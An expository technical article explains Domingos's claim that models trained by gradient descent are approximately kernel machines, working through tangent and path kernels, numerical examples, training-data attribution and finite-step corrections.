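# Networks trained by gradient descent as kernel machines, and the path-kernel view of training-data attribution

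## Kernel machines, gradient descent and tangent kernels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the examples are no longer needed, because the weights alone determine every prediction. A kernel machine, an older kind of predictor, keeps its examples. To make a prediction, it compares the new input with each stored example and adds up the similarities, counting some examples more heavily than others.

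*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, always produces something close to a kernel machine, so a deep network's weights are in effect a blend of its training examples. The calculation behind this argument also underlies several methods of training-data attribution, which try to trace a prediction back to particular training examples.

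### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a similarity score for two inputs that comes from a dot product. Take a rule Φ that turns an input x into a list of numbers Φ(x), its feature vector. The kernel for Φ is

K(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′),

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Columbia University's *Notes on the Perceptron algorithm and kernel methods* (2025) give an example with inputs made of bits. For three bits, let Φ record, for every possible group of positions, whether all the bits in the group are 1. There are eight groups, counting the empty one, so the feature vector has eight entries. The inputs 110 and 111 have four of these features in common, and K is 4. There is also a shortcut, which is to count the positions where both inputs have a 1 and raise 2 to that power. With a hundred bits nobody could write the feature vector down, yet the kernel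 still takes only one pass over the input.

Any function of this form is symmetric in its two inputs and positive semi-definite, meaning that for any inputs xᵢ and any numbers cᵢ, the double sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) cannot be negative. This is because the sum equals the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ). Conversely, every symmetric, positive semi-definite function is a dot product in some feature space.

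A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples. A classifier may then take the sign of the result. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, state when a model that is linear in its features takes this form: its weight vector must be a linear combination of the training examples' feature vectors.

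In the standard definition, the kernel is fixed before training, and training sets only b and the aᵢ. These are constants, so the test point x, the input whose prediction one wants to explain, affects the prediction only through the similarities K(x, xᵢ). This restriction matters because if the coefficients could change freely with x, a single training example with non-zero similarity to x could reproduce any function.

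### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, shows how a model that seems to store only weights can be a kernel machine. It classifies an input x as +1 or −1 by the sign of w · x. The weight vector w starts at zero, and the algorithm goes through the training examples one at a time. It leaves w unchanged when the prediction is right. After a mistake on example xᵢ with label yᵢ, it adds yᵢxᵢ to w.

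So w is never anything but a sum of the examples that caused mistakes, each with its label as a sign. The quantity that decides the prediction is therefore

w · x = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

with one term per mistake. This is a kernel machine whose kernel is the ordinary dot product. The coefficient of an example is its label times the number of mistakes the algorithm made on it. And since the examples enter only through dot products, one can put another kernel in place of the dot product and run the same algorithm in that kernel's feature space, without ever writing out a feature vector. Freund and Schapire (1999), who built a later variant of the perceptron, trace the use of kernels here to work by Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer in 1964.

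### Gradient descent and gradient flow

Gradient descent starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the targets. The total loss L is a sum of one loss per training example. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply L rises with each weight, and every step moves the weights the other way:

w ← w − ε ∇L(w).

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. By the chain rule, ∇L is a sum over examples, and the term for example i is ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) is that of the model's output on xᵢ with respect to the weights. The loss derivative ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the model's output. For the squared error ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the loss derivative is the residual, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

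In linear regression f(x) = w · x, so ∇f(xᵢ) = xᵢ and each step adds multiples of the training inputs to w. For example, a model might start from w = (0, 0) and train with ε = 0.5 on two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1 and x₂ = (1, 1) with target 0. The residuals are −1 and 0 at the first step and −0.5 and 0.5 at the second, so after two steps w is (0.5, −0.25), which equals 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂. For the test point x = (2, 1), w · x is 0.75. The sum over examples gives the same output, because the dot products of x with x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The coefficients 0.75 and −0.25 are the same for every test point. If training had started from a non-zero w₀, the prediction would also include the untrained model's output, w₀ · x.

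Steps of finite size are awkward to analyse, so theorists usually shrink them. The lecture notes *Optimization* (2024) do it by counting each step as ε units of time. As ε goes to zero, the jagged path of the weights becomes a smooth curve that obeys

dw/dt = −∇L(w).

This is gradient flow, an idealization that sometimes fits actual training poorly. According to the same notes, neural networks routinely train with steps larger than the classical condition for a steadily falling loss allows.

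### The tangent kernel

In a neural network, unlike in linear regression, ∇f(xᵢ) depends on the current weights. Suppose the weights take one very small step on account of example i alone. They move by −ε ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), and to first order the output at a test point x changes by

−ε ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

The dot product of the two gradients is the tangent kernel at the current weights. It is a valid kernel, with the gradient ∇f(x) as the feature vector of x, and it measures how much a step taken for one input changes the output for another. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, calls it the empirical neural tangent kernel, often shortened to eNTK, and notes that the terminology is not quite standard.

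A model with two weights, u and v, is enough to see how this kernel behaves. Let f(x) = ux + v²x². The gradient is (x, 2vx²), so the tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = xx′ + 4v²x²x′².

For the model f(x) = ux + v²x², the tangent kernel between the inputs 1 and −1 depends on the weight v. When v = 0.1, its value is −0.96, and a small gradient step that raises the output at −1 lowers the output at 1. When v = 1, its value is 3, and the same kind of step raises both outputs. If we replace v² with v, so that f(x) = ux + vx², the gradient with respect to the weights becomes (x, x²). This doesn't depend on the weights, so the kernel stays constant during training. The new model is linear in its weights, although it is still nonlinear in x. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, prove that a tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights.

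### Very wide networks

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but some become closer to linear as their width, the number of neurons per layer, increases. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks whose weights start as standard Gaussian random numbers and whose layers divide their sums by the square root of the width. They proved that, as the width grows, the tangent kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed limit, called the infinite-width NTK. This limit depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the particular random draw. They also proved that under gradient flow the kernel stays at this limit while the network trains.

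Liu and colleagues give a calculation for one hidden layer that shows why. Let the network have m neurons and a single number as input:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼx),

where σ is a smooth activation function, each vⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1, and only the wⱼ train. Its tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = (xx′/m) Σ σ′(wⱼx) σ′(wⱼx′),

an average over the m neurons. An average of many independent random terms settles near its expected value, which is why the starting kernel no longer depends on the draw.

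Whether the kernel then changes depends on the second derivatives of f. Here the only non-zero second derivatives are vⱼσ″(wⱼx)x²/√m, one for each neuron. They shrink as m grows, while the length of the gradient stays about the same. To fit the targets, the weight vector has to move a distance that does not shrink with width. But the curvature along the way tends to zero as the width grows, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change over any fixed distance. Liu and colleagues extend the bound to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, provided the output layer is linear.

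With a fixed kernel, training on squared error has a known solution. Let G be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, y the list of targets and y₀ the list of the untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. If G is invertible, the network trained to convergence predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with a = G⁻¹(y − y₀),

where f₀ is the untrained network. This is ordinary kernel regression, the limit of kernel ridge regression as the ridge penalty goes to zero. The coefficients form one list that serves for every test point. The leftover term f₀(x) does vary with x, but it comes from the random start, and Sutherland mentions symmetric ways of setting the initial weights that make it exactly zero.

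These results do not automatically apply to a network of ordinary size, because the theorem concerns the infinite-width limit. At any finite width, the tangent kernel is random at the start and changes during training. In a small experiment by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide visibly grew over 200 steps, while that of a network 10,000 wide barely changed. Even in a very wide network, the kernel can still change. Liu and colleagues show that a non-linear function on the output makes the kernel change at any width, and that a narrow layer in the middle generally does too.

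*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that multiplying a model's output by a large enough factor makes essentially any model train as if it were linear in its weights, provided its output starts near zero. Liu and colleagues deny that this explains the wide-network result, since the networks in that theorem do not start with outputs near zero. On either account, near-linear training is a special regime, and the *Optimization* notes say that practical networks operate outside it because their linear approximations perform substantially worse than the networks themselves. Sutherland adds a theoretical reason for doubt. A fixed kernel means fixed features, and on some problems, even one as simple as learning a single ReLU neuron, gradient descent on a network needs far fewer examples than any kernel method.

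### Two meanings of attribution

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys the many methods for identifying which training examples shaped a prediction, which do not all measure the same thing.

In one sense, an example's contribution is its effect during the training run that took place. Each step used certain examples to update the weights, and each update changed the output at the test point, so we can credit every example with the changes it caused. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide up the change in loss this way at each step, and their exact scores add up to the total change over the run. They want to measure contributions to the specific model that somebody will use. They object that retraining measures an example's average contribution to the learning algorithm and cannot distinguish between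 two models that came from the same algorithm with different random choices.

The other meaning is counterfactual and refers to what changes when the model is retrained without the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd define the leave-one-out effect as the loss at the test point after training without the example, minus the loss after training with it. Computing this for all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, and more in practice, because two runs on identical data can differ at a given test point. The number of runs needed to estimate one example's effect to within a standard deviation σ grows like 1/σ².

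The two meanings can give different answers for the same training example. Suppose the model is f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and the training set contains the example x = 1, y = 1 twice. Gradient descent brings w to 1, and the two copies contribute equally at every step, so each gets half the credit for the prediction at x = 1. But if one copy is deleted and the model is retrained to convergence, w still ends at 1, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. Both answers are correct, because the equal split describes how the copies contributed to the trained weights, while the leave-one-out effect predicts what deleting one would do.

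Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish retraining, which is used to study the training algorithm, from methods that use saved checkpoints to study the training trajectory. Some recent work, such as *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), falls between the two. It uses a trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which drops an example from a single update and replays the rest of the run as it was. This gives a counterfactual effect specific to that run and that update. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes, in reviewing this line of research, that the same example can have different effects at different points in training.

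### The claim

Domingos's theorem describes the actual training run. In the limit of gradient flow, it adds up the tangent kernel along the path of the weights and expresses the final output as the initial output plus one term per training example. From this he concludes that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, and he doubts the common view that they succeed by discovering new representations of their data.

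A proof can settle whether the formula holds, and for which training methods. Whether the formula describes a kernel machine is partly a question of definition because, as Domingos remarks, his aᵢ and b depend on the test point. Chen and colleagues observe that such a model can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Measurements are needed to find out how much the tangent kernel changes in a network of practical size. Retraining is needed to test whether the terms of the sum predict what removing an example would do.

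## The theorem and its proof: a trained model as a sum over its training examples

Domingos assumes that a model's output is a differentiable function of its weights, and that gradient descent trains it on a loss with one differentiable term per training example. He assumes nothing about layers, widths or random starting weights, so the theorem covers linear regression as well as deep networks. He proves that, as the learning rate goes to zero, the trained model's output at a test point x takes the form

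f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ P(x, xᵢ).

Here b is the untrained model's output at x, and P is the path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernel along the path that the weights took during training:

P(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, x′) dt.

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at the model's weights at time t, and T is the total training time. P is a valid kernel because the tangent kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite at every moment, and a sum of such functions has both properties.

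Most of the proof derives an exact expression for the change in the model's output as a sum over training examples. The last step puts this sum in the form of a kernel machine, and most of the problems with the theorem come from that step.

### The integral identity

Under gradient flow, the weights obey dw/dt = −∇L(w). As they move, the output at x moves too. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the dot product of the output's gradient with the velocity of the weights:

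df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dw/dt = −∇f(x) · ∇L.

Because the loss is a sum over training examples, ∇L is the sum of the terms ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where ℓ′ᵢ is the loss derivative. Substituting this sum leaves a dot product of two output gradients in each term, which is the tangent kernel:

df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

At any one moment, the right-hand side is a kernel machine in the strict sense, since the numbers −ℓ′ᵢ(t) are the same for every test point. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, conclude that what is exactly a kernel machine is the model's rate of change. The equation itself is older than Domingos's theorem. Jacot and colleagues had it in 2018, for networks of finite width, before they let the width grow to make the kernel constant. Domingos leaves the network finite and the kernel free to change, and integrates both sides from the start of training to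 the end:

f(x) at time T = f₀(x) − Σ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

This integral identity is exact for gradient flow. Each training example contributes one term, and the terms add up to the whole change that training made to the output at x. An example contributes nothing while either its loss derivative or its tangent kernel with x, which measures their similarity, is zero.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, give this identity as Domingos's theorem without taking it further. They define the loss as an average over the N training examples instead of a sum, which puts a factor 1/N in front. They also show that a learning rate that varies over time only adds a factor inside the integral.

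The proof requires gradients to exist all along the path, so Courtois and colleagues assume a model that is twice continuously differentiable in its weights. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, s), which has a corner at zero, but allows networks with smooth substitutes such as GELU.

We still have to train the model before we can use the identity to predict, because the kernel Kₜ depends on the weights at time t, and those depend on all the training up to then. This is true even if we also write each training example's output as a sum of kernel terms, so that, apart from the initial model, the training data enter only through kernels, as Domingos remarks.

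### The last step: multiply and divide

In a kernel machine, each term is a coefficient times a kernel value. The terms of the integral identity don't have this form, because the loss derivative and the tangent kernel both change over time and sit together under the integral. Domingos separates them by multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel P(x, xᵢ). The coefficient is then

aᵢ(x) = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

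He describes aᵢ as the average of −ℓ′ᵢ along the path, weighted by the tangent kernel. The step is algebraically valid wherever the path kernel is not zero, but it makes the coefficient depend on the test point x, which the standard definition of a kernel machine does not allow.

Domingos replies that the aᵢ still play a similar role to the example weights in a perceptron or a support vector machine, since an example gets a larger weight if the loss was more sensitive to it during training. In the slides of a later talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he argues more briefly that the coefficients depend on x only through kernels. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, consider this dependence on x a limitation and look for a way to remove it.

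The problem disappears if the tangent kernel stays constant during training. The kernel then comes out of both integrals and cancels, so aᵢ is the average of −ℓ′ᵢ over time, which is the same for every test point. The linear regression in the previous section is an example. Averaging each training example's two residuals and changing the sign gives 0.75 and −0.25, the coefficients found there. Courtois and colleagues point out that for linear regression the formula is exact even with finite steps.

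Even with a constant kernel, a small coefficient does not mean that the training example had little effect. Suppose f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0 and a single training example x = 1 with target 1. Under gradient flow with squared error ½(f − 1)², the weight at time T is 1 − e⁻ᵀ. The path kernel between x and the training example is xT, so the coefficient is (1 − e⁻ᵀ)/T, which is about 0.63 at T = 1, 0.1 at T = 10 and 0.01 at T = 100. Between T = 10 and T = 100 the model hardly changes, but the coefficient falls tenfold because it averages the residual over the whole training time, and the residual is nearly zero for all of the added time. The path kernel grows tenfold over the same period, so its product with the coefficient stays almost the same.

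### A worked example with three weights

When the kernel changes during training, things get stranger, and a very small model is enough to see it. Let the input x have two coordinates and let

f(x) = a(b · x),

where a is one number and b is a list of two. (In this example, a and b are weights, not the coefficients and the initial output of the theorem.) This is a linear network with one hidden neuron. The derivative of the output with respect to a is b · x, and with respect to b it is ax, so the tangent kernel is

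K(x, x′) = (b · x)(b · x′) + a²(x · x′).

*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies this model because it is about the simplest one whose kernel can either stay almost constant or change a lot, depending on the starting weights and each layer's learning rate.

Training starts from a = 1 and b = (0, 1) and takes two steps at learning rate 0.5. The only training example is x₁ = (1, 0), with target 1 and loss ½(f − 1)².

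At the start, the output on x₁ is 0 and the loss derivative is −1. The gradient of the output is 0 for a and (1, 0) for b, so the first step leaves a unchanged and moves b to (0.5, 1). The output on x₁ is now 0.5 and the loss derivative is −0.5. The gradient for a is now 0.5, while the gradient for b is still (1, 0). The second step adds 0.25 times this gradient, giving a = 1.125, b = (0.75, 1) and an output of 0.84375 on x₁.

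Now compare this with the sum from the theorem, with x₁ itself as the test point. The integral becomes a sum over the two steps, each counted as 0.5 units of time. The tangent kernel of x₁ with itself is 1 at the first step and 1.25 at the second. The contribution is therefore

0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.8125,

against a true change of 0.84375. The missing 0.03125 comes from the second step, in which both a and b move. The output is a product of the two, so its change includes the product of their changes, 0.125 × 0.25. The gradient at the start of the step leaves this out. Under gradient flow the quantity a² − |b|² would stay constant, as Kunin and colleagues show, whereas here it goes from 0 to −0.25 and then to about −0.30. A step of 0.5 is plainly too large for this model to follow the flow closely. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas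 in Machine Learning*, derive a correction for gradient descent that is proportional to the learning rate and involves the curvature of the loss.

The following table repeats the calculation for four test points. There is still only one training example, and the coefficient is always its coefficient.

| Test point | Tangent kernel with x₁, step 1 | Tangent kernel with x₁, step 2 | Path kernel | Coefficient of x₁ | Contribution of x₁ | True change in output |
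|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.722 | 0.8125 | 0.84375 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (1, −4) | 1 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.3125 | 0.34375 |
| (1, −4.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 0.28125 |

The quantity being averaged, −ℓ′, was 1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second for every test point. An ordinary weighted average of these values must lie between 0.5 and 1, but at (1, −4) the average is 2.5.

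The reason is that the weights in this "weighted average" are tangent kernel values, which can be negative. Each step's share is its kernel value divided by the total of the two. At (1, −4) the total is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the first step has a share of 4 and the second a share of −3. The shares add up to 1, but the average is 4 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is larger than both values being averaged. At (1, −4.5) the two kernel values add up to zero, so the shares are undefined. Training still changed the output there, and most of the change comes from the contribution of 0.25, which no coefficient can reproduce by multiplying a kernel value of zero.

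This can happen even though the kernel is positive semi-definite. The kernel value between an input and itself cannot be negative, so the coefficient is a true average when the test point is the training example, as in the first row of the table. But two different inputs can have a negative kernel value.

If we move the test point from (1, −4) to (1, −5), the path kernel becomes −0.125 and the coefficient becomes −1.5. Along the way, the contribution falls smoothly from 0.3125 to 0.1875, but the coefficient grows from 2.5 without limit, then returns from large negative values to −1.5. This happens because the coefficient is the contribution divided by the path kernel, which passes through zero.

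The coefficient can be undefined even under gradient flow, the exact setting of the theorem, so taking smaller steps doesn't help. From the same start, the second coordinate of b never moves, because x₁ has a zero there. Since a² − |b|² stays at 0, the weights therefore end at about a = 1.27 and b = (0.79, 1), where the model fits the target exactly. Along the way, the tangent kernel between (1, −4) and x₁ falls steadily from 1 to about −0.91. The path kernel therefore rises and then falls, and it passes through zero if training continues long enough. The contribution is still positive at that moment, because the residual was larger early on, when the tangent kernel was positive, and so the coefficient is undefined.

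### Other losses, regularization and mini-batches

Domingos adds several remarks that adapt the formula. One of them avoids the division. If the loss derivative stays inside the integral, we can define a loss-weighted path kernel,

∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

and every coefficient becomes −1. In the worked example, this function has the value −0.25 at (1, −4.5), and the formula holds there as it does anywhere else. But this is just the integral identity under another name, and the new function is not a kernel as usually defined. It contains the loss derivative of only one of its two inputs, the training example, so it is not symmetric. The variant moves the difficulty out of the coefficients and into the kernel.

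The loss can be any differentiable function of the output. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Domingos takes the output to be the probability p that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is then −ln p and its derivative is −1/p, so an example with p = 0.01 has a loss derivative of −100. In a two-class classifier, one could instead take the output to be the score that the model converts into a probability. For an example of the positive class, the derivative would then be p − 1, whose magnitude never exceeds 1. Both choices are legitimate, but they explain different outputs and give the training examples different coefficients, so anyone who reports the coefficients should say which output they refer to.

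Regularization adds a penalty R(w) to the loss, usually to keep the weights small. The penalty belongs to no particular example, so Domingos puts its effect into b, which gains the extra term

−∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x) · ∇R dt.

Adding a penalty changes the meaning of b more than the remark suggests. Without one, b is the untrained model's output, which one can compute before seeing any data, but a penalty makes b depend on the whole path of the weights and therefore on every training example. In the model f(x) = a(b · x), for instance, the common penalty (λ/2)|w|² gives the extra term −2λ∫f(x) dt, where f(x) is the model's output at x at time t in training. The examples' contributions no longer add up to the total change in the output, since the penalty accounts for part of it.

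In practice, networks train on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data, instead of all the data at every step. Domingos handles this by multiplying the term for example i by an indicator that is 1 when the example is in the current batch and 0 otherwise. An example then contributes to the sum only at the steps that used it. He states this in a remark without a detailed proof and leaves open whether the theorem extends to further variants of gradient descent. Guo and colleagues later proved versions of the theorem for the expected output under mini-batch training, with and without momentum, and under the adaptive optimizers RMSprop and Adam.

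### What Domingos concluded from the theorem

Domingos's first conclusion is about interpretability. People often call deep networks black boxes because their weights have no obvious meaning. According to Domingos, the weights do have one: they are a superposition of the training examples, with each example represented by the gradient of the model's output on it. We can see this by integrating gradient flow directly, without any test point:

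w(T) = w(0) − Σ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ) dt.

He adds that the path kernel gives the right space for finding training examples similar to a test point. Others had searched for neighbours by ordinary distance between inputs. In the worked example, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a dot product of zero, yet training on one changed the output at the other by 0.125.

The formula for the weights is correct, but it is of limited use for interpretation. Many different sets of examples could have produced the same final weights, so recovering each example's contribution also requires the path the weights took during training, or at least some saved points along it. And with a million training examples, the sum has a million terms. It is a useful explanation if a few of them dominate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

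Domingos draws a bolder conclusion about memorization. He argues that the theorem helps explain two observations he cites, that deep networks often perform much like kernel machines and that they often seem to memorize whole training examples and replay them. In a 2020 University of Washington interview, *Uncovering secrets of the black box*, he went further and said that all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples and compare new ones with them.

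Whether the theorem implies that a network memorizes its data depends on what "memorize" means. The theorem shows that training builds the weights out of contributions from the examples, but not that the examples are still there in a form the model could replay. For instance, it also applies to a linear regression with two weights and a million noisy data points. The final weights are a sum over the training examples, but nobody could recover the million targets from two numbers, and the model would not reproduce them as outputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network can replay its training examples.

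Domingos also uses the theorem to explain brittleness, the way a network's performance can fall off quickly as a test point moves away from the nearest training example. He says this is to be expected of kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces. But "kernel" has two meanings here. Shalizi (2026) explains in *How Statistics and Machine Learning Came To Have Two Different Kinds of Kernel Methods* that statisticians use the word for kernel smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of the training targets, with more weight on nearby examples. A kernel machine is a sum of kernel values with fixed coefficients, and its kernel doesn't have to shrink with distance. Some functions, such as the Gaussian, can be used in both methods.

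Domingos cites results on high-dimensional spaces, but they concern smoothing kernel estimators and don't automatically carry over to path kernels. In the worked example, the contribution of x₁ at the distant point (10, 0) is 8.125, ten times its contribution at x₁. The model may well be wrong so far from its data, but fading influence of the training example would not be the cause.

Courtois and colleagues tested how networks extrapolate, and they read the theorem much as Domingos does. They trained a network to fill in a shape when given its outline. It reached almost 100% accuracy, but failed on shapes that differed too much from those in the training set. They then tried a one-dimensional version of the task on rows of 128 pixels, where the correct rule is to count the outline pixels from the left and fill wherever the count is odd. They designed an architecture that can carry out this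 rule exactly, and training found the rule when the layers were wide enough. A network trained on rows with 10 outline pixels had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on rows with 20. A small change to the architecture, such as a larger convolution, stopped the network from converging.

Courtois and colleagues take the failures as support for the view that networks trained by gradient descent only interpolate between their examples. Their one success is a problem for this use of the theorem. The integral identity has the same form whether or not a network has found the right rule, so it can't explain why only some networks extrapolate. The difference must lie in the particular kernels, which depend on the architecture and the training path.

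Domingos thought the theorem was good news for kernel methods. A network doesn't need the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples that a conventional kernel machine uses, which becomes unmanageable for large datasets. The network's architecture can also build knowledge about a problem into the kernel. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so its kernel reflects that an object can appear anywhere. Because the kernel compares gradients, two inputs can be similar even if they are far apart as lists of numbers.

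Domingos considered his most significant conclusion for deep learning to be that networks do not discover new representations, contrary to the common view. He argues that deep networks rely on predefined features, just as older methods rely on features designed by people. In a deep network, these features are the gradients of a function that the architecture fixes in advance, and gradient descent merely selects among them. If he is right, researchers who want machines to learn new representations need something better than gradient descent.

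The architecture fixes the formula for the gradients. In the worked example, the features of an input x are always b · x and ax, but their values depend on a and b, which training changes. The tangent kernel between (0, 1) and (1, 0) was zero at the start and 0.5 after one step. If it had stayed zero, training on x₁ would never have affected the output at (0, 1), so the whole change of 0.125 there comes from a similarity between the two inputs that did not exist before training.

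## Finite steps, mini-batches and Adam: extended formulas and numerical checks

Domingos's theorem describes training in infinitely small steps on the whole dataset. In practice, training takes finite steps, with learning rates typically between 0.00001 and 0.1, according to Courtois and colleagues. Each step uses a random batch of examples, and an optimizer such as Adam rescales the gradient before the weights move. One way to adapt the formula is to record the steps that a particular run took and add up their effects. Another is to keep a smooth path and work out how far real training departs from it.

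### The discrete sum

The simplest change is to replace the integral in the integral identity with a sum over steps, using a first-order Taylor expansion of the output at each step:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) − Σᵢ Σₛ εₛ ℓ′ᵢ(s) Kₛ(x, xᵢ),

where εₛ is the learning rate at step s and Kₛ is the tangent kernel at the weights before it. The table in the previous section used this sum.

Courtois and colleagues proved that the error is of order Σ εₛ², the sum of the squared learning rates. Besides a smooth model, they assume that the gradient of the loss cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The error comes from the next term of the Taylor expansion, which for a single step is about

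½ εₛ² ∇Lᵀ ∇²f(x) ∇L.

Here ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The error is large where the output at x curves sharply in the direction of the step, and it is zero for linear regression because the output is linear in the weights.

With a constant learning rate ε and a total training time T, there are T/ε steps, so the squared learning rates sum to Tε. For a fixed T, the error should shrink in proportion to ε once ε is small enough. In the three-weight example from the previous section, two steps of 0.5 left a gap of 0.031 at the training example. Four steps of 0.25 leave 0.022, and eight steps of 0.125 leave 0.012.

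The theorem bounds the error only up to an unspecified constant times the sum of squared learning rates. Courtois and colleagues trained a network with 151 weights on 1,024 points in the plane, taking 10,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The sum of squared learning rates in that run is 1, so we cannot tell from the bound alone whether the discrete sum is accurate for that network.

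They also extended the sum to models with several outputs, such as a classifier with one score per class. The tangent kernel between two inputs then becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of outputs. For example, a step that raises the score for "3" on a training image may also change the score for "8" on a test image, and one entry of the matrix measures this effect.

### The exact path kernel

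Bell and colleagues remove the error of the discrete sum completely. A training step takes the weights from one setting to the next, and we are free to imagine any path between the two. They choose the straight line. Along it, the weights move at a constant velocity, which is a sum of training gradients computed at the start of the step. The gradient at the test point, however, changes along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in output over the step is exactly

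−ε Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) ḡₛ(x) · ∇f(xᵢ),

where ḡₛ(x) is the test point's gradient averaged along the line, and the training gradients keep their values from the start of the step. As an algorithm, the method works like this:

1. Train the model, saving the weights before the first step and after every step.
2. For each step, load the weights from before it and compute the output gradient and the loss derivative of every training example.
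3. Compute the test point's gradient at many evenly spaced points on the line to the next saved weights, and average the results.
4. Take the dot product of this average with each training gradient, and multiply it by −ε and by that example's loss derivative.
5. Add up the results over all examples and steps, and add the untrained model's output.

If step 3 uses a single point, at the start of the line, the algorithm gives the discrete sum again.

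In the three-weight example, the first step is unaffected. In the second step, averaging the test gradient at x₁ raises its dot product with the training gradient from 1.25 to 1.375, which closes the gap:

first step: 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5

second step: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.375 = 0.34375

The total is 0.84375, the true change in the output.

Bell and colleagues point out that the same argument works whenever each update is a sum of training gradients, which covers mini-batches and changing learning rates. If an update also reuses gradients from earlier steps, the formula needs one more sum. They leave open what happens with optimizers that use second derivatives.

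The total is exact, but its division among the training examples depends on the choice of path. Bell and colleagues note that changing the weights one at a time would give the same outputs. The individual contributions may differ. Suppose the output at a test point is the product uv of two weights, and a step moves both from 1 to 2, u entirely because of example A and v entirely because of example B. The output rises by 3. On the straight line, each example contributes 1.5. If u moves first, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2. The straight line is a natural choice because it treats all weights alike, but the training run does not determine which path to use. The choice matters little for small steps, because the disagreement comes from the product of the two changes.

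### Reconstructing trained networks

Bell and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem with three classes. They drew 1,000 points per class from Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, each with standard deviation 1. The class means differed only in the first two coordinates, which were (1, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 5). They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to classify the points, using full-batch gradient descent. With 100 integration points per step, the sum over training examples matched the network's output to machine precision.

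The result is notable because ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness conditions that Courtois and colleagues require. A corner in the activation function invalidates a Taylor expansion across it but usually has little effect on an integral, because the output is still continuous and normally has only isolated corners along the line.

Bell and colleagues then looked at the kernel values behind the predictions at the three class means. These values did not follow the ordinary distance between training and test points. Some training points near a class boundary counted slightly more than the rest of their class. They attribute this to the late stage of training, when the few points still on the wrong side of the boundary supply most of the gradient.

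Their second test trained a convolutional ReLU network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They again used the full dataset at every step and saved all the weights. They compared the network's predictions with the reconstruction at 1, 10 and 200 integration points per step, and found the result very sensitive to this number. An accurate match required a careful approximation of the integral, so the discrete sum was not good enough for that run. We do not know how large its error was, because they present the comparison as plots without error figures.

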